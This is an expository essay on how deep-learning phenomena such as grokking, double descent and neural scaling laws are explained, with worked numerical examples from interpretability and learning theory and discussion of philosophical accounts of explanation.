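For the apple, a researcher might gradually cover the written word, record how CLIP's probabilities change, and fit a line. Let w be the visible share of the word and D the difference between the exponents for "iPod" and "Granny Smith". With invented numbers again, the result might be

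D = −3 + 8w

With the whole word visible, D is 5 and "iPod" gets 99.3%. With half of it visible, D is 1 and "iPod" gets 73%, and with none of it visible, D is −3 and "iPod" gets about 5%. CLIP doesn't contain this formula. But if the predictions are roughly right, we can learn from the formula that the word is what makes CLIP favor "iPod", and about how much of it has to be visible. Anyone who takes w to stand for writing in general would wrongly expect "iPod" again when the word on the paper is "pizza". It would also be a mistake to look for a place in the network where a number is multiplied by 8.

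Ayonrinde and Jaburi class explanations that rely on idealisations as "epistemic" rather than "ontic", which puts them outside mechanistic interpretability. Applied strictly, this would exclude a great deal, because any short description of a mechanism omits some details and simplifies others. But they also accept that the right level of precision depends on what people want to do. A rough explanation may be enough to steer or monitor a model, but guaranteeing that it is safe requires a much more exact one. The sensible reading is that a mechanistic explanation may approximate quantities but may not include parts that the model doesn't have. On this reading, the formula for D explains CLIP's behaviour but not its mechanism.

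Some purposes, such as repair, require more than a rough explanation. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) argues that people cannot repair a technology they don't understand when it fails to work as intended, and that this creates ethical problems for chatbots. It recommends studying scientific explanation, which can help engineers identify the questions they must answer before the use of AI has a sound scientific basis.

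Explanation could plausibly make a network understandable in this modest way, but the claim about repair is too strong. People made CLIP's mistake much rarer by giving it better labels, without needing to know anything about its neurons. However, that repair works only for pictures in which someone has foreseen a note on an apple. To find out whether the same weakness affects shop signs or subtitles, researchers can either test them all or work out how the network gets from letters to concepts.

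## Explaining one phenomenon at a time: grokking and double descent

Jeffares and van der Schaar define a deep-learning phenomenon as "interesting and unusual behavior observed in deep nets", a phrase they take from a 2019 workshop's call for research. Researchers must also be able to isolate and analyse the behaviour for it to count.

Behaviour is unusual only if it conflicts with an expectation. In grokking, a network improves enormously on unseen examples long after it has mastered its training examples, when most people expect little further improvement. In double descent, a model does worse on unseen examples and then better again as people add parameters, although textbooks warn that a model with more parameters than it needs will fit the noise in its data and do worse. These expectations let us ask precisely why the improvement in grokking comes late, rather than early or never, and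 why the error in double descent falls again rather than continuing to rise.

### A late jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables, including one for division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder, so 3 + 4 = 2 modulo 5, because 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The network trained on half of the division table. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or order, so it had to learn from the examples how the symbols relate.

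After fewer than 1,000 training steps the network was almost perfect on the half it had seen. On the other half it hardly improved until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to become almost perfect.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. When Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of one table, whose entries are ways of reordering five objects, removing each percentage point of data lengthened the typical delay by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose roughly together. *Weight decay*, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the number of examples a network needed compared with most other settings.

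### How a network adds on a circle

A year later, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to generalise after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

The algorithm places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. With modulus 5, each number is worth 360°/5 = 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

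- for 3: cos A = −0.809, sin A = −0.588
- for 4: cos B = 0.309, sin B = −0.951

It then combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.809

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.588

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the angle for 2. To produce an answer, the network gives every candidate c the score cos(2π(7 − c)/5), which is largest when c is the right remainder:

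| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With modulus 113, if adding 1 meant a rotation of 360°/113, an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network avoids this problem by using five circles at once, on which adding 1 means a rotation of 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle. Nanda and colleagues call these multiples the key frequencies. If the circles count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5, because it scores 1 on each circle, and an answer that is off by one gets about −2.

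The network's first matrix turns the numbers into cosines and sines, the attention heads and the neuron layer do the multiplications, and the last matrices compute the scores.

### Checking the explanation by removing parts

Many algorithms give the right sums, so correct answers alone are poor evidence that the network uses this one. Nanda and colleagues therefore removed parts of the network's computation (*ablation*) and compared the results with what the algorithm implies.

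Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the final scores raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Ten directions in the neuron layer's activations correspond to the key frequencies, a cosine and a sine for each. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (a loss of 4.73).

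These are interventions in Woodward's sense, and because they concern intermediate steps, they are evidence of explanatory as well as behavioural faithfulness. They also show roughly how complete the explanation is. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 fit less well, so the explanation describes some components only roughly, even in a tiny network with one task. The other ablations suggest, however, that this matters little for the sums.

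### Gradual change beneath the jump

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for traces of it earlier in training. They defined two *progress measures*, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and are causally connected with it. *Restricted loss* is the loss when one keeps only the key frequencies, so it falls as the circular algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when one removes the key frequencies. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm.

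| Passes through the data | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000: clean-up | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Continues to fall |

The network had already built its general solution by the time accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Some invented numbers show how a gradual shift can have an abrupt effect. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the circular algorithm adds 4 to the score of the right answer while the remaining memorisation adds 8 to the score of a wrong one. The network gets the pair wrong. It still gets the pair wrong when the scores have shifted to 5.9 against 6.1, but gets it right at 6.1 against 5.9. If most unseen pairs switch from wrong to right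 at about the same time, accuracy rises sharply.

Both measures require the key frequencies, which nobody knows until the network has finished learning. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints, and they have done so most completely for grokking. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come, that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

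### Two algorithms for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. When they changed the architecture so that attention gave every token a constant weight, the resulting network still learned to add, but by a different method, which they call the Pizza.

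The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. With modulus 5 again, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77), at 252°. The midpoint between 0 and 2, which have the same sum modulo 5, is (0.10, 0.29), in the opposite direction, at 72°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. These lines divide the circle into slices.

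The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do on a clock face, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The network makes up for this by using several circles on which different pairs are opposites. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

The weakness also helps to tell the algorithms apart, because the Pizza's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. Other networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel or used more complicated methods.

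The explanation by Nanda and colleagues is therefore correct for their networks but wrong for others that do the same task equally well. Finding out how a particular network adds requires looking inside it. Part of the explanation still applies to those other networks, because the Clock and the Pizza both represent numbers as points on circles.

### Why does generalisation come so late?

The progress measures describe what happens during the long delay before the network generalises, but they don't explain why it memorises first or why it ever stops relying on memorisation. Several groups have tried to explain this.

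Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the loss that training minimises when there is weight decay:

L(θ) = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖², the sum of the squared weights, penalises large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit both get every training example right with the same confidence, but the first needs a ‖θ‖² of 100 and the second only 40. Training can then lower the loss by strengthening the second and weakening the first, even though accuracy on the training examples is already perfect. Varma and colleagues call the second circuit more *efficient*. Grokking occurs if the network also learns this circuit more slowly than the first.

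They then reasoned that a memorising circuit needs larger weights for every additional example, whereas a generalising circuit does not. Below some critical amount of data, memorising should therefore need smaller weights than generalising. They predicted that a network which had already grokked would forget the general solution if they continued training it on a small enough part of the data. When they tried this, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero once the dataset was below a certain size. That size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as they had also predicted. Near the critical size, a few networks settled at middling accuracy, such as 83%, which the theory allowed but did not imply.

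Nobody had reported this behaviour before, so the successful predictions are strong evidence for the account. But the account relies on weight decay, and Power and colleagues used none in their famous run with division modulo 97, though some later papers say they did. Varma and colleagues admit that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent has a built-in tendency with a similar effect. They also don't explain why generalising circuits are slower to learn, which is one of the two reasons the jump comes late.

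The initial weights can affect this speed. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training data straight away, but its weights then take a long time to shrink into that range. Liu and colleagues produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic.

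Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, argue that the network has to find a good structure. They build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which states that a large untrained network contains a small subnetwork that could do as well if trained alone. They took a network that had grokked, kept only its most important connections, reset these to their initial values and trained it again. The delay almost disappeared, but it remained in full networks whose initial weights had the same overall size and in networks that other methods had made equally sparse. This suggests that the size of the initial weights is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence against Varma and colleagues' claim, which is about how large the weights of each solution have to be. It is also not surprising that a network learns quickly if its connections come from one that has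 already found the solution.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, argue that the delay depends on whether a network memorises faster than it generalises. They measured how long small transformers of many sizes took to memorise random answers and how long they took to generalise on modular division. They estimate that these networks can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Memorising the 6,328 entries in half of the table for division modulo 113 takes about 43,300 bits, so a network with about 55,000 parameters should have enough capacity. Yet networks with ample capacity to memorise still generalised without delay. Grokking became consistent only at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

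Song and Ye extrapolated from these measurements that no network of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. Their method predicts where grokking starts less accurately, because its estimate of the crossing point is systematically off.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Liu and colleagues, and Song and Ye, explain when memorisation is learned first, and Varma and colleagues explain why it eventually gives way to generalisation. Of the four accounts, only Varma and colleagues' efficiency account both identifies a cause and led to the discovery of new phenomena, so it is the strongest candidate to explain the jump, at least where there is weight decay.

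### Error that falls, rises and falls again

Double descent concerns the size of a model rather than the length of its training. As a model gains parameters, its error on unseen data first falls because it can capture more of the real pattern, then rises because it also starts to fit noise. The error peaks near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model can first fit its training data perfectly, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named the effect in 2019, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it to work by physicists in 1989.

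A made-up example with a single training point shows why a model at the threshold can predict badly. The target is 1, and the model predicts it from a feature that happens to be 0.1. With one weight, the only perfect fit is w = 10. If the feature is 1 in a new case, the model predicts 10, which is probably absurd. Adding a second feature with the value 1 gives infinitely many pairs of weights that satisfy 0.1w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the smallest pair is about (0.10, 0.99). The model still fits perfectly, but neither weight is extreme.

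At the threshold, only one solution fits the data, even if it is erratic. Past the threshold, many do, and the result depends on which one training selects. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the second descent as a probable result of *implicit bias*, the tendency of training procedures to favor certain solutions without being explicitly designed to. For linear models like the one above, the standard method picks the solution with the smallest weights.

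Regularisation, meaning any deliberate pressure towards simpler solutions, removes the peak for the same reason. Suppose we add a penalty of 0.1w² to the squared error in the model with one weight. The best weight is then 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 0.9 instead of 10. The model no longer fits its training point, but its predictions are no longer absurd. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that developers nearly always regularise, if only by stopping training early, and that we should not expect double descent when they do.

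They also question whether the number of parameters is a good measure of complexity. Wilson thinks it is a poor one and prefers *effective dimensionality*, which counts how many parameters the data really determine:

N = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

Each λᵢ measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in one direction, and α is a constant. If three directions have values of 10, 10 and 0.01, and α is 1, N is about 1.8, and the third direction adds almost nothing. In Wilson's examples, an image classifier and a linear model, effective dimensionality rises up to the threshold and then falls along with the error. If this is the right measure, the largest models are simpler than those at the peak, and the old rule that too much complexity does harm still holds.

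This removes much of the mystery, but effective dimensionality, unlike the number of parameters, is known only after training, so it can't tell a developer in advance which size to choose. Wilson concedes that the measure also depends on how one writes down the model. And the curve need not have exactly two descents. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work by Belkin and colleagues in which the curve can have any number of peaks, depending on the data and the learning method.

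### Are these phenomena edge cases?

Jeffares and van der Schaar think researchers should stop treating grokking and double descent as puzzles to solve for their own sake. They call both phenomena *edge cases*, which challenge our intuitions but hardly ever appear when people train networks for practical use. Double descent is generally absent from studies of how language and vision models improve with size. Grokking weakens as datasets grow, and attempts to find it in its standard form in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. In images or text, it appears mainly when researchers make the initial weights far too large. The lottery ticket hypothesis seems to be true, but nobody has a practical way of finding the subnetworks it describes before training.

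Even so, 149 of the papers accepted at a single conference in 2024 mentioned at least one of these three topics. Jeffares and van der Schaar want this work to aim for *broad explanatory theories* of general matters, such as how error depends on complexity, rather than *narrow ad hoc hypotheses* that fit one phenomenon after the fact. They value double descent because it made researchers reconsider the supposed trade-off between complexity and error. They say grokking suggests that when a network's behaviour changes suddenly, we should look for a better measure that reveals steady improvement.

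Their evidence about practice is convincing, but someone who wants to understand networks rather than improve them can have other reasons to study an edge case. Modular addition is a good test of interpretability methods because people can check the proposed algorithm in full, which they can't yet do for a chatbot.

The line between narrow and broad findings is also gradual, as Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge. The five key frequencies are a very narrow finding, but work on the same toy problem also led to the much broader idea that training shifts towards solutions that need smaller weights.

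### Looking for grokking in language models

During *pretraining*, the first stage of a language model's training, the model sees most of its text only about once, unlike in the arithmetic experiments. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it became and stayed low, and they measured generalisation with benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and a specialist subject.

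They conclude that grokking of the original kind, where a model memorises most of its data at around the same time and later improves on most of the test, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". They instead report *local* grokking. They grouped texts by when the model had memorised them, grouped questions by when it began to answer them correctly for good, and paired groups with similar content. In these pairs, accuracy jumped some time after the loss had flattened.

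This evidence is weaker than the name suggests. A group of questions that all became permanently correct at the same checkpoint must show a jump in accuracy there, whatever the model is doing. Only how late the jump comes could be informative, and that depends on how Li and colleagues paired the groups. "Memorised" is also misleading here, since they grant that the loss on a text can be low before the model has ever seen it.

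Their findings about the inside of the model are more interesting. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many subnetworks. After the loss on related texts levelled off, their paths through the model generally kept becoming more alike, which might mean that the model was replacing separate solutions with shared ones. The similarity of the paths correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy (0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value). But with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that rise or fall steadily during training will correlate strongly.

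Varma and colleagues had already given a reason why a large model should not grok as a whole. Arithmetic networks jump because they have only two kinds of solution, an inefficient one that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these presumably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Many small transitions at different times would add up to a smooth curve. The lack of a jump in pretraining is therefore not evidence against their explanation, which could hold for individual circuits. Nobody has confirmed this, and doing so would be hard because efficiency is not well defined for circuits that each do only part of a task.

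### One framework for several phenomena

Wilson disagrees that each of these phenomena needs its own explanation. He discusses double descent together with two others: networks with far more parameters than training examples generalise well, and networks that do well on real data can also fit completely random labels (*benign overfitting*). In his view, none of the three is unique to neural networks, and decades-old ideas explain them all.

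The central idea is a *soft inductive bias*, which allows complicated solutions but prefers simple ones. Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, and uses the high powers to fit the data perfectly when they are pure noise.

A theorem makes this precise. Let h be the function a model has learned, R̂(h) its error rate on n training examples, and R(h) its expected error rate on new ones. Before seeing the data, someone assigns each possible function a weight P(h), with larger weights for simpler functions. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

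R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

If P(h) depends on how far h can be compressed, then log 1/P(h) is roughly 0.69 times the length of the compressed file in bits. Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 50,000 training images and δ is 0.05. If the network compresses to 8,000 bits, its error on new images is at most about 24%. If the labels were random, with ten classes, any file that reproduces them would need about 166,000 bits, and the bound would exceed 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore different for learning and memorising, although the training error is zero in both cases, and it doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters. Researchers have used a bound of this kind to guarantee an error below 16.6% for a real image classifier with millions of parameters.

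This is the kind of unification Kitcher had in mind, since one pattern of argument applies to several phenomena, and to polynomials as well as networks. It weakens the claim that existing explanations each cover only one phenomenon. Wilson's argument does not include grokking, but it might extend to it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and other models that are not neural networks, and suggest that it can occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. The efficiency account is broadly similar, with small weights as the form of simplicity.

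The theorem implies that a network which fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but it doesn't explain why training finds such networks. Wilson's partial answer is that simple solutions take up an increasing share of the possible weight settings as networks grow, but he calls the question open. The bound also doesn't depend on how a network computes its answers. If a Clock network and a Pizza network have the same training error and compress to files of the same length, the bound is identical for both.

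## Laws that describe a network without describing its parts

Results like Wilson's bound don't describe the algorithm a network has learned. If they can still explain something about the network, then explaining a phenomenon doesn't always require knowing how the network produces it, and the second premise of the pessimistic argument is too strong. Learning mechanics, the proposed science of the training process, consists largely of such results.

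### Five kinds of evidence for a theory of training

Simon and colleagues give five reasons to think that a mathematical theory of training is taking shape:

- Theorists can work out the whole course of training for some simplified networks.
- Networks become easier to describe if one imagines them infinitely wide or deep. Physicists likewise derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to real gases.
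- Some aggregate quantities, such as the loss, follow simple formulas.
- Researchers can work out how the settings of training depend on each other. For example, doubling both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, often leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged.
- Very different networks often behave alike.

One of the solvable cases is a network of several layers without the nonlinear function. It can compute only weighted sums, but it learns in stages, as real networks often do. In the simplest version, let s be the strength of a pattern in the data and u the amount of it that the network has learned. Then

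du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow while u, the strength the network has learned so far, is near 0. It then speeds up, and stops when u reaches s, the pattern's full strength. If u starts at 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 at time 1.0, but takes until about 3.5 to half learn a pattern of strength 1. The network therefore learns stronger patterns first, and we can derive this without examining any neuron.

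One empirical law concerns *sharpness*, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the current weights. When researchers train a typical network on all its data at once, the sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. A network with a single weight w shows why 2/η matters. If the loss is λw²/2, the sharpness is λ, and each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, the critical sharpness is 20. At 19, the factor is −0.9, so w swings back and forth across zero by less each time. At 21, the factor is −1.1, so the swings grow. In a real network, growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Theorists can describe this correction quantitatively but can't yet explain why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

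Simon and colleagues acknowledge that such results are far from a theory of language models. Each solvable case covers only a small part of what real networks do, and nobody has unified them. For now, they hope for "local theories" of parts of training, and they expect the eventual theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. Much of the work also relies on the unproven belief that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis.

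### Predicting the loss of a model nobody has trained

The best-known laws of deep learning relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of each quantity, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Within a wide range, the width and depth of the network hardly mattered. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, their formula was

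L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Here, ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 0.84:

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 18.7% |

A developer who had trained only the two smaller models could multiply 2.38 by 0.84 and expect a loss of about 2.0 from a model with ten billion parameters. The developer could also see that lowering the loss takes large increases in size, since doubling the size lowers it by about 5%. This agrees with the "few percent" that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives for a doubling of size or data.

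The formula can't hold for ever, because it implies that the loss approaches zero, and no model can predict every next word with certainty. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind added a floor E in their work on a model called Chinchilla. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) uses the same form, where D is the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

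The floor changes the predictions. Suppose data is plentiful and E is 1.5. The losses of the two smaller models in the table exceed the floor by 1.33 and 0.88, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the excess by 0.66. The predictions for the two larger models are then 2.08 and 1.88 instead of 1.99 and 1.67.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) found that the constants DeepMind had published for this formula didn't fit DeepMind's own data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. Justifying an uncertainty as small as the published one would have taken over 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. With corrected constants, the formula agreed with DeepMind's two other estimation methods.

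However, a good fit doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula matches DeepMind's data well when fitted to all of it. Its predictions were much worse when the largest run used for fitting took a fiftieth of the computation of the largest run being predicted, and they worsened as that gap grew.

The practical advice has changed too. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size (N) against data (D). Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla results implied that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. The general form of the law has therefore held up better than any particular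 set of constants.

### Where do the exponents come from?

Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Several theories yield power laws, but from different causes, such as the geometry of the data or the way networks pack many features into few neurons. A power law alone is therefore weak evidence for any of these theories. Predicting the exponent before training would be a better test, but no theory can yet do this across realistic settings.

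*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, for the case where only the amount of data limits the model. It starts from two regularities in text. The correlation between words n tokens apart falls roughly as n^−β. Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict, but once n tokens are known, the uncertainty that further text could still remove shrinks as n^−γ.

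With P training tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√P. A real correlation stands out from this noise only up to the distance where n^−β equals 1/√P, which is n = P^(1/2β). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, what remains is the uncertainty due to not using text further back, and the loss approaches its floor as

P^−(γ/2β)

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. With these values, ten times as much text should let a model use words 3.7 times further back and reduce the excess loss by about 35%. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both are consistent with the losses of small transformers the team trained.

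They fitted nothing to the curves they wanted to predict, which makes this a much stronger result than another good fit. They had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models, because counting all possible contexts is infeasible, but different architectures gave consistent values. The main limitation is scale. Their experiments covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000, and the theory doesn't cover model size.

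### Tuning a small model instead of a large one

Developers usually find a good learning rate by trying several, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. They can't simply reuse the best rate from a small model, because under the standard setup the best learning rate falls as networks get wider (have more neurons per layer).

If a neuron's inputs are 1 or −1 and its initial weights are random, the products of inputs and weights partly cancel when added. With 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1, their sum is typically about 1 in size. Developers make the initial weights smaller in wider networks to keep the sum at that size, so with 10,000 inputs the weights would be ±0.01. The changes made in training don't cancel, because each weight moves in the direction that reduces the network's error. If a training step changes every weight by 0.001, the sum changes by 0.1 with 100 inputs but by 10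 with 10,000, which is about ten times its initial size. Dividing the wider network's learning rate by 100 brings the change back to 0.1.

*Maximal update parameterisation*, often written μP, applies this kind of reasoning to every layer. It splits the learning rate into two factors:

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

Theory supplies the exponent c, which is −1 in the example, so the developer only has to tune η₀. The method also divides the network's output by the width rather than by its square root, so that the weights inside have to change more to compensate. Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed in 2021 that under any such scaling, unless training explodes or achieves nothing, the hidden activations of a very wide network either change during training, as they do under maximal update parameterisation, or barely change, so that the network learns no new features.

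Simon and colleagues reproduce results from a later experiment by Yang's group, which trained transformers of various widths on Wikipedia text. With the standard setup, the best learning rate fell as the width increased. With maximal update parameterisation, it stayed nearly the same, so a developer can tune the learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one.

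This looks like a real explanation. It identifies a proposed cause of the normal drift in the best learning rate, and the drift nearly disappears when researchers remove that cause, as Woodward's account requires. It refers to the architecture and the update rule but not to anything the neurons represent. It is incomplete because the theory describes infinitely wide networks. Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully account for how well the method works at realistic widths, which depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as networks grow.

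### How many sudden steps make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how scaling laws can be compatible with the sudden jumps in grokking. They suppose that predicting text requires a great many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call *quanta*. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first.

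Suppose that each prediction depends on one quantum, and that the chance of needing the quantum of rank k is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the chances add up to 1. Let the loss on a prediction be b before the network has learned the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the average loss

Lₙ = a(p₁ + … + pₙ) + b(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

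The approximation replaces the infinite sum with an integral. Taking α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1 shows how good it is:

| Quanta learned | Exact loss | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.0579 | 0.0608 |
| 100 | 0.00605 | 0.00608 |
| 1,000 | 0.000608 | 0.000608 |

Learning each quantum lowers the loss in a single step, but the steps soon become too small to see. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the excess loss falls as N^−α. If a network also needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

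Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed the formula with α = 0.4. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Networks generally learned each subtask suddenly, and learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly, much as the model predicts.

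The evidence from language models is weaker. In the Pythia family, the loss of the six smaller models fell with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest didn't fit the trend and Michaud and colleagues left it out. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting these tokens depends on many quanta, but they concede that gradual learning might be the simpler explanation.

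They then looked for the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those for which the loss had similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients mean the model uses the same parts of itself to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory implied −1.083. They call this encouraging because the method is uncertain by at least 0.2. But α is the size of the exponent minus 1, so the measurement is compatible with any α from about 0.04 to 0.44.

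This uncertainty greatly affects how practical it would be to explain a network piece by piece. Michaud and colleagues write that if their hypothesis is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta. With α = 0.24, the ten most common quanta would cover half of all predictions, and about 8,400 would cover 90%. With α = 0.083, covering half would take about 2,400 quanta and covering 90% would take about 600 billion, far more than the Pythia models could have learned.

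*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model to motivate a joint law for size and data, arguing that both limit how many quanta a network can learn. The quanta model treats quanta as independent, but Michaud and colleagues point out that they may depend on one another, as multiplication depends on addition.

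### Do such laws explain anything?

On Hempel's account, a scaling law can explain why a model has a loss of 2.0, since the loss follows from the law and the model's size. The law also meets much of Woodward's standard, because making the model larger lowers the loss by a predictable amount. But the law doesn't explain why the loss depends on size in this way. Explaining that requires something like the quantisation model or the theory by Cagnetta and colleagues.

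It isn't obvious that these theories can explain real networks, because they leave out almost everything about them. The philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defended such explanations in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a computer model of a fluid, in which particles hop between the points of a grid and bounce off one another. Water molecules don't move this way, but on a large scale the particles flow through a pipe as water does, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains the flow because physicists can show that most differences between the grid and real fluids have no effect on large-scale flow, not because it accurately describes the causes at work in water. Systems that share large-scale behaviour in this way belong to the same *universality class*.

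In a 2015 reply, Marc Lange objected that this account may reduce to the view it is meant to replace. The grid and the water share at least whatever puts them in the same class, and perhaps that shared feature explains their behaviour. He also argued that the account is too symmetrical, because if belonging to the same class is enough, water explains the grid's behaviour just as well as the grid explains water's.

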